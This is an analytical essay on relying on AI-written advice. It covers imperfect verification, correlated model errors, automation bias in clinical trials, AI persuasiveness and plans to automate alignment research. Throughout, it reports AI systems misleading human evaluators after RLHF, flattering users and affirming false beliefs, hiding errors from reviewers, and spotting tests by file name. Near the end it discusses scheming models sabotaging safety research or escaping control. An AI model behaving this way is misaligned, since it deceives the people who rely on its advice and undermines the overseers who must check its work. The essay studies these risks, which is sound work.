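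The example assumes that drafts are independent and that the proportions stay fixed, which may not hold. An AI that sees the reviewers' comments might learn to fix its errors or to hide them. If reviewers reject half of the sound drafts, the share of accepted drafts that are sound falls to 1 in 11. The problem disappears if the check lets no errors through, so that *c* is zero, as when a program verifies each step of a mathematical proof. An accepted proof is then sound however many attempts it took.

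More checking of the same draft can also help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated checks of one answer from repeated attempts to produce an answer that passes. If two extra reviewers each caught six out of seven convincing errors, and their misses were independent, they would reduce those errors 49-fold, enough to reach 90%. The second reviewer would add nothing if both missed the same errors.

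Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write many programs for each task, then took the programs that passed a standard set of tests and ran them through a much larger set. Weaker models' programs failed the larger set more often, and in many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. When the researchers weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. When they weighted the harm heavily enough, the best limit was zero.

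Stroebl and colleagues also found that later successes were less reliable, because models solved the easy tasks early and left the hard ones. With the invented numbers, if half of a laboratory's tasks are easy and half are hard, about 84% of the drafts it accepts at the first attempt are sound, compared with about 31% of those it accepts at the sixth. A laboratory should therefore record how many drafts it rejected before accepting one. The study covered only coding and used models that are now old, but the ceiling it describes applies to any check that passes some wrong answers.

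Training can select for errors that people find convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models did not improve at the task, but people misjudged their work more often. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Human experts face the same pressure. A scientist who tries several analyses and submits the one that journals are most likely to accept is also revising until something passes. Ioannidis lists flexible methods, financial interests and competition between teams among the conditions that make false findings more likely. The difference is one of degree, because few scientists can write seventeen versions of a paper, about the average number the hard task requires, while an AI can do so easily, and training repeats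 the selection over a vast number of graded outputs. The difference is probably largest where graders can measure only approval, because elsewhere failed experiments and crashed programs correct both people and AI systems.

### Mistakes and arguments that people do not recognise

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a reviewer's long experience of where people tend to go wrong carries over to AI work. In their example, an AI builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. The model under test could realise from the name that it is being tested. This mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small details of style, so a model might also identify a test through clues that no reviewer would think to check.

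There is also evidence that AI errors resemble human ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". Across five subject areas, the models' average bias had a correlation of 0.87 (1 is a perfect correlation) with that of human forecasters on questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared. On technology questions, both groups overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

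Five subject areas are too few to settle the matter, and the match disappeared on the smaller set of later questions. Measuring average bias also doesn't detect a bizarre step in a single argument, so an AI could easily share the forecasting biases of its human sources and still reveal its tests in a file name.

Reviewers need to look for both familiar and unfamiliar errors. They may miss a familiar error because they hold the same false belief, and an unfamiliar one because no person would have made it. Spiro is more worried about familiar errors. A forecaster with a biased view may change it after talking to a colleague who disagrees, but an AI that learned from the same sources as the forecaster will probably confirm that view.

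A more speculative problem is that an AI may make arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a solution to the alignment of superintelligence might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than any person could read. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about the protein that people must take on faith. Ministers already rely on arguments they cannot follow in fields like epidemiology and reactor design, but other epidemiologists and engineers can follow those arguments and object to them. If an AI's reasoning is beyond every human expert, no human can check it in this way, though another AI might.

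Proof-checking software is a partial solution, because it lets people trust a proof without understanding it. But it only checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it would not have caught the false assumption behind the risk estimate in Case C.

### More work than reviewers can read

An AI that writes ten times as many reports as people do, at the same error rate, makes ten times as many errors. Reviewers will probably also catch a smaller share of those errors if their total hours stay the same, because they will have less time for each report. A team with 400 hours a year can spend 20 hours on each of 20 reports, but only two hours on each of 200.

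The team could review 20 of the 200 reports properly and ignore the rest, so volume is more a choice by the institution than a property of AI advice. But the unread reports may contain the best work. If the team asks an AI which 20 matter, Bowkis and colleagues point out, it has to trust the AI's judgement about what is important. A competitor who reads less carefully may also move faster.

The team could have a second AI do the reviewing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a procedure for economic theory in which one model proposes results and another tries to refute them. Its author warns that a flawed step would go unnoticed if both models accepted it. Whether AI review can keep up with AI output therefore depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

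### The same error in many places

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

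Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

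n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between models from Google alone. Leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding the smaller models raised the effective number of judges, but the larger group did not beat the three leading models' majority vote on the same questions.

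Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among these models could have produced the right answer on those 17 problems. Voting can also fail when at least one model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model.

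Different models do not always deviate in similar ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although other models in the study deviated in very similar ways. Two models may therefore give fairly independent advice on one subject and fail together on another. An institution would have to measure how often its models fail together on the kinds of questions it asks.

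Users who all consult the same model get even less variety. For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an error correlation of about 0.9 between repeated answers from one model, and about 0.6 between answers from different models. People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less so. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between his three models' forecasting errors, and cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. More measurements support this difference than any other proposed difference between AI and human error.

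A shared error in the models matters only if people adopt it. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but no more than he would expect from forecasters who were learning the truth. His test was too weak to rule out a modest influence. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than the models he used, so they had little reason to copy the models.

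Outside such communities, institutions often end up with the same system for practical reasons. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few institutions can afford to build their own, and that US federal agencies use the same service to screen job applications. Systems that share only some components can also produce similar results. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems with shared training data reliably produced more similar outcomes for the same individuals. For systems adapted from one general-purpose model, the effect depended on how developers had adapted it.

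A shared error is dangerous mainly because it makes failures happen at the same time, even if it doesn't make them more frequent. Suppose 100 countries each ask an adviser whether a new crop strain is safe to plant, and each adviser has a 1% chance of wrongly saying yes. If the advisers err independently, one country on average loses its harvest and can buy food from the other 99. The chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in a million. If all 100 countries ask the same AI, the average is still one failed harvest, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 do, leaving no country with food to sell. Human advisers fall between these extremes, since they read the same journals and may trust the same seed company.

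Economists and philosophers have studied this as algorithmic monoculture, mostly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock. In its model, two firms each hire the best remaining candidate. A shared algorithm may rank candidates more accurately than either firm's own method, so each firm prefers it. Yet the two firms together can end up with worse employees, because the second firm's choice no longer draws on new information, as it would if the firms used separate methods.

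Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, in which Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated the harm. Human recruiters share biases too, for example in favour of attractive candidates, and one algorithm is easier to inspect for discrimination than many that interact. A shared algorithm can also combine the judgements of several algorithms. In their simulations, this did slightly better than separate algorithms and clearly better than one ordinary shared algorithm. They take more seriously the objection that employers using a single algorithm may never try out candidates it has wrongly ranked low.

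One of Hedden and Raghavan's best arguments does not carry over to catastrophes. Critics fear that a shared algorithm will shut some applicants out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that because the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whichever algorithm firms use. When an algorithm wrongly rejects one candidate, another gets the job. The number of failed harvests is not fixed. Their point about inspection does carry over, because a regulator who finds an error in one shared adviser can warn all 100 countries at once, provided the warning comes before they plant.

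### Reversible and irreversible decisions

Human experts also seek approval and share biases, so these faults are not peculiar to AI. For reversible decisions, this similarity is reassuring, because institutions have long experience of getting useful results from unreliable experts by asking for replications, seeking rival opinions and dropping policies that fail. The similarity offers little comfort for irreversible decisions, such as whether to release Case C's insect. Human advice on that decision could also be disastrous, so there is reason for caution about both kinds of adviser.

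AI advice may also be wrong less often than human advice. Where errors are easy to repair, that is a good reason to use it, even if some of its errors are strange. But the overall error rate doesn't reflect how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human advisers err in 10% of reports and reviewers catch nine errors out of ten. Then 1% of reports contain an error that reaches the decision. If an AI errs in 4% of reports but reviewers catch six errors out of ten, 1.6% of reports contain such an error. The AI's advice is then more dangerous to act on when the results can't be undone, even though the AI makes fewer errors.

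With different numbers, the AI would be the safer adviser, and a government that refused its advice on principle would be choosing the greater risk. The relevant figure is the rate of uncaught errors on the kind of decision being made. An average over easier questions is a poor guide to that rate, because the share of accepted work that is sound can fall from 91% to 17% as the task gets harder. Even with a lower error rate, a shared adviser could cause many failures at once. If the shared crop adviser erred half as often as the separate ones, all 100 harvests would still have a 0.5% chance of failing together.

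Correction by trial is the strongest of the replies where trials are possible. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and nobody had come to great harm from believing in it. Moonesinghe and colleagues show that a published finding is likewise more likely to be true once it has been replicated. Trials could also raise the share of sound plans in the hard task, which starts at 17%. If a small trial exposes 90% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, the share of sound plans among the survivors rises to about 66% after one trial and about 95% after a second, independent trial.

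Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They think it may fail completely in alignment research, because a laboratory may discover the error too late, as in Case A. Small trials also miss rare failures. To be 95% confident that the risk in Case C is below one in a thousand, the state would need about 3,000 releases in a row without a failure. The state can learn something from testing caged insects, but such tests leave out the wild population in which the mutation would spread.

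Researchers could still compare human and AI advice without taking such risks. They could plant known errors in reports written by humans and by AI, give them all to the same reviewers, and count how many errors the reviewers miss. This would estimate the miss rate only for the kinds of errors the researchers thought to plant, which probably exclude the strangest ones.

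## When people trust AI advice and when they do not

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which advice a physician had received gave the first group an average score of 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

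The gap is an average over all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. However, the trial compared physicians given flawed advice with physicians given good advice, not with physicians given none. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors.

### Too much trust and too little

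Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the bias to the limits of human attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of software that helps doctors make decisions, and documented how often the bias occurs and what reduces it.

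Overreliance is broader and includes any case in which people rely on advice more than its accuracy warrants, for instance because they cannot check it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people use a computer's advice less than its accuracy warrants. Reliance is justified when it matches the adviser's accuracy on the question at hand.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians ignored good AI advice and how often they followed bad advice. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time, ignoring good advice in about a third of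 these cases. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in the remaining cases. The advice still helped overall, with 110 answers corrected and 23 spoiled, because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

Doctors in other trials have gained much less from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) attributes much of physicians' scepticism to models not showing how they obtained the evidence for a diagnosis. Such scepticism can also be disastrous. If the AI in Case B had correctly recognised the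 missile movements as defensive, ministers who ignored it might have started the same war.

### When the advice is wrong

Two studies show that bad advice can strongly affect people who do well without it. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested a tool that predicts which intensive-care patients will need emergency attention. They describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. For each case, they had no AI help, the AI's prediction, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

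Participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies without AI, so a 100% loss is as large as the entire gap. Participants given misleading predictions mistook emergencies for routine cases and vice versa, including in cases they handled easily without help. The figures come from the most accurate and most misleading predictions, so they indicate how much a prediction can change a nurse's level of concern but not how often this happens on a ward.

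In the second study, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.

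Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an AI system that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By a strict definition, adopting the AI's error did harm in 12 of those 120. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong was higher than 7%.

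These rates are hard to compare. The lung system made its own errors, while Dratsch's team chose the errors in the mammogram study and made them far more common. A planted error may be more or less convincing than one that arises from training.

### A good track record

People have good reason to trust an adviser they know has often been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge matters. Psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and never did with others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. Only some students learned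 the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of students who adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Student's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation? | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, with low confidence | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Right or wrong, with low confidence | No | 90% | 89% |
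| Right, with about 95% confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Right, with about 95% confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to partly distrust a model that was always wrong. Without feedback, the model's accuracy made no detectable difference to their trust (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). The researchers estimated that unsure students in the first experiment would have changed their answer about 40% of the time anyway. Trust began high and fell only when students saw errors, though Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as students saw the model give correct answers. In a further experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

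The students who had received feedback could judge roughly how often the model had been wrong. The model had been instructed to mislead the students, but they couldn't distinguish this from honest mistakes. People who stop trusting an adviser may therefore still choose the wrong remedy, because honest mistakes and sabotage need different remedies.

Even a well-documented record can mislead people when it comes from easier questions than the ones they now face. Suppose a ministry has checked an AI's answers to 1,000 routine questions and found 990 right. It is sensible to trust the next routine answer. If an error would cost £10,000, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is 1% of that, or £100, so a £500 check would waste money.

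The ministry now asks whether the insect in Case C is safe to release. The AI might be right 99% of the time on questions this hard, or only 40%. Both possibilities fit the routine record equally well. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence,

odds after the record = odds before × (chance of this record if the AI is good at hard questions ÷ chance of this record if it is bad at them)

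The two chances are equal, so the odds do not change. If the ministry thought the possibilities equally likely before it checked 1,000 answers, it should still think so afterwards. In practice skill carries over to some extent, so the record is weak evidence. But the ministry can't tell how weak without testing the AI on hard questions whose answers it knows.

Including hard questions in the record may not solve the problem. If ten of the 1,000 questions are hard and the AI gets four of them right, its overall accuracy is still about 98.4%, so the ministry has to look at the ten separately.

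Users can also misjudge an AI tool's record. The AI Frontiers article cites a METR study in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that greater reliability could make people check less, but his essay, which credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as contributors, offers no data of its own. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) found, from interviews and other qualitative evidence, that users who encountered made-up facts became more careful depending on the stakes and the subject, rather than rejecting AI altogether.

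### Fluent presentation

People also trust advice because it reads well. Jones and colleagues compared the effect of full conversations to that of a single line that gave the AI's answer without reasons. The AI's final answer was always false, and the student's own answer was right. The single line persuaded 17% of students, while the conversation persuaded 42%.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After studying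 transcripts and practising against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

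The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These systems were instructed to persuade, unlike most AI advisers. The results are therefore better evidence of what a system could do if it tried to convince people, as in sabotage, than of what ordinary advice does. But the finding about claims is also relevant to honest advice. The forty-page assessment in Case A contains far more claims than anyone could check in an afternoon, and a reader may take their number as a sign of quality.

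Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An institution that can wait before it decides may benefit from this, but the ministers in Case B have only hours.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing too. In the dermatology study, physicians kept 23 of 25 correct answers after receiving wrong AI advice when they judged that no source supported it. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions where a source seemed to support a false answer may have been harder.

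Flattery can also make advice attractive. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the student was the strategy most associated with their advisers' success. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, rating each for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand received it. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

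In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. A few users acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, or later regretted messages it had written for them. Yet users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that trains models on such ratings could reinforce this behaviour.

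Neither study varied flattery while holding the rest of the advice constant, so neither shows that flattery makes people follow bad advice. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually could not see what users did next. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong recommendation, add praise for the user's judgement in one group, and count how many people in each group acted on the recommendation.

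### Pressure of time and competition

Someone who doubts AI advice may still follow it because checking takes too long. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, which stayed at about 7% of assessments. Time pressure appeared to make their judgements less accurate when they gave in, but there were only 38 such cases, so the researchers reported averages without a formal statistical test.

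Competition can have a similar effect on a whole organisation. The managers of the laboratory in Case A may know that someone should rebuild the safety assessment from the data, which would take three months. If they expect a rival to release a comparable model in one month, they may accept the draft despite their doubts. Teaching them to judge AI advice better would not help much, because they already judge it correctly. They need a later deadline or a rule that also binds the rival.

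### What reduces overreliance

Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not always enough. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly when it was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a larger benefit from expertise in a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, where the odds of automation bias at the higher training level were 0.09 times those at the lower one. That study had just 20 residents, and according to the paper, the result needs to be confirmed in larger groups. Morey and colleagues write in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

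Experience probably helps most when it gives people their own evidence, such as when a radiologist can see a tumour that the AI missed. The researchers in Case A have no comparable experience because nobody has yet observed the successor in use.

General warnings and training do not seem to be enough. Jones and colleagues told students in the first two experiments that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Without feedback, 89% of unsure students still adopted the answer of a model that had been wrong four times in a row. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Neither study had a comparison group without the warning or training, so the warning and the training may each have helped somewhat.

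A warning about the specific case has worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects.

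The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families, so it can expose an error only if at least some of them recognise it. Chen's finding that all 67 models failed on the same 17 mathematics problems suggests that all three could miss the same error. The light might well then be green, and the physician would trust the wrong answer more than without the light.

Explanations have a poor record as a safeguard against flawed AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the nurses' study, adding notes on vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference either. An explanation helps people catch an error only if they can check the explanation against something they know independently.

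A second opinion is one way to get an independent comparison. *AI Consilium* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI assessed cases separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it after. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

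Having more people review AI advice might catch more errors. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the AI's error. If three such physicians decided independently, all three would give up the correct answer about 28% of the time, and at least one would object the other 72%. This calculation is an illustration rather than a measured effect, and it fails if the physicians see each other's verdicts or find the same source convincing for the same reason.

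Feedback reduced reliance on a consistently wrong adviser more clearly than general warnings did. Among students who were confident and right, feedback cut the share who followed the adviser from 48% to 21%. But these students learned the correct answer within minutes. The laboratory in Case A can't get that kind of feedback, because the first clear evidence that the successor is dangerous comes after its release.

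### From individuals to institutions

Participants in these experiments usually decided alone, within minutes or hours, on cases where a mistake hurt nobody. A government or a laboratory can require several people to approve a decision and can send back a weak report. The planted errors were also unusually common, appearing in half the cases in both ChatGPT trials. In ordinary use, rarer errors would do less total harm, but people might be less alert to each one.

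A trial in real clinics gives some reason for optimism. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart and found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's output. The trial provides little evidence of how they would have responded to a convincing error, since it covered assisted consultations in general, not specifically those where the chatbot was wrong.

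Review procedures protect an institution when reviewers have their own evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse. Approval from three people adds little if all three read only the AI's summary. Soldiers and officials in a crisis may lack the time, while researchers who review AI-written work may lack the evidence. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't serve as estimates of how often a whole institution would act on flawed advice. People's difficulty in recognising a convincing error probably does carry over to institutions, because their reviewers are individuals too.

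Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together before deployment, on cases where the AI does well, badly and in between. They report that the AI tools they tested had all looked impressive on their own, which put organisations under pressure to adopt them. Joint tests are slow and expensive, but they can reveal rare failures that an average score hides. An institution could extend them to its full review procedure and count how many errors get past everyone who has to sign off.

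## The argument about AI-written alignment research

An institution can plant errors in a report and count how many its reviewers miss, but only if somebody knows the right answer. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so alignment researchers can't use this test for the errors that matter most. AI companies nevertheless expect their own models to do a growing share of alignment research. This could lead to Case A, in which a laboratory deploys a dangerous successor because of a flawed safety assessment.

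### Each model helps to clear the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a sequence. A laboratory starts with a model, Agent 0, that it has good reason to think is not scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align a slightly more capable model, Agent 1. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which includes an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. The hope is that if each step in capability is small, each model can do the research needed to align its successor, all the way to superintelligence.

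People do less of the work as the sequence goes on. At first, AI systems run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people choose the questions and judge what the results mean. Later, AI systems invent new methods and measurements and draft the assessments. Human researchers then read the results and decide who gets resources, roughly as a funding body does.

The case for having AI do alignment research is mostly about time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that once AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable, human safety researchers, who are few and slow by comparison, would fall behind. He thinks an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and would help enormously in building one. He finds the alternatives, such as a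 long global pause, no more comforting.

Bowkis and colleagues list three ways the plan can fail. Agent 0 may be scheming after all and sabotage the research. The team may find no way to align the next model and know that it has failed, in which case the laboratory can still stop. Or the team may believe that it has succeeded when it has not. The argument that this false success is a serious danger, even without any sabotage, has five premises:

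1. Laboratories will rely on AI for alignment research.
2. Much of this research is hard to check.
3. Undetected errors will therefore enter the overall safety assessment.
4. A laboratory cannot safely discover by trial that an assessment is wrong.
5. Laboratories will act on the assessment.

The conclusion is that a laboratory may deploy a dangerous model in good faith.

The step to premise 3 assumes that AI research contains errors and that reviewers miss some of them. Both are likely, and reviewers may find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. The errors must also tend to make dangerous models look safe, because wrongly judging a safe model dangerous wastes money but doesn't lead to the conclusion. They probably do, because the people who judge the research usually hope to release the model.

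Even a small error rate could matter over a long sequence of assessments. As a hypothetical example, suppose each assessment has an independent 2% chance of clearing a dangerous successor. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is about 18%.

### Wentworth's version

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth distinguishes early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research, from the superintelligence that comes later. He argues that superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has first solved some hard technical problems. In most of the futures he imagines, the early AI kills nobody, but it contributes to the catastrophe by failing to solve these problems while the laboratory believes they are solved. He calls this the median path to doom and says he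 gets it by extrapolating the major laboratories' current behavior.

He adds several variants. In some of them the laboratory hardly tries:

- It never asks its alignment team to use the AI on the problems of superintelligence.
- Its leaders want the team's work mainly for appearances.
- The team finds a solution, but a large organisation implements a simplified version that doesn't work.

In others, the laboratory tries and its checks fail:

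- The AI flatters the team with clever arguments that its favourite ideas will work.
- The team asks the AI to attack its own proposal. The AI produces arguments with lethal loopholes, because it is easier to find an argument that these particular researchers like than to solve the problem.
- Someone examines the AI and correctly finds that it is not scheming, though this does not mean that its solution works.
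- A researcher invents a way to tell real solutions from slop, but it doesn't measure what the researcher thinks it does.

The correct finding that the AI is not scheming may be the easiest of these to overlook. Even if a perfect lie detector showed that the AI believes its own proposal, the proposal could still be wrong.

The variants in which the laboratory hardly tries do not depend on all five premises, because a laboratory that never asks for AI-written alignment research can't be misled by it. Refuting the five-premise argument would therefore address only part of Wentworth's worry. One commenter objected that no technical research can fix reckless leadership. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding still helps, because leaders and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering.

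The task becomes harder with more than two stages, because people need the earliest AI to be safe and must also get each later AI to solve the problems of the one after it.

Wentworth argued against giving much priority to AI control, a research programme that designs safeguards to work even if an AI tries to defeat them. He thought that scheming by early AI accounted for only a small part of the risk. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied in the comments. He accepted the post as a reasonable account of control's limits, but was unconvinced that control should receive less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that preventing early AI systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research was robustly good, and that the burden of proof was on anyone who would ignore the problem. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AI as part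 of control.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their real disagreement without debating it. He expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

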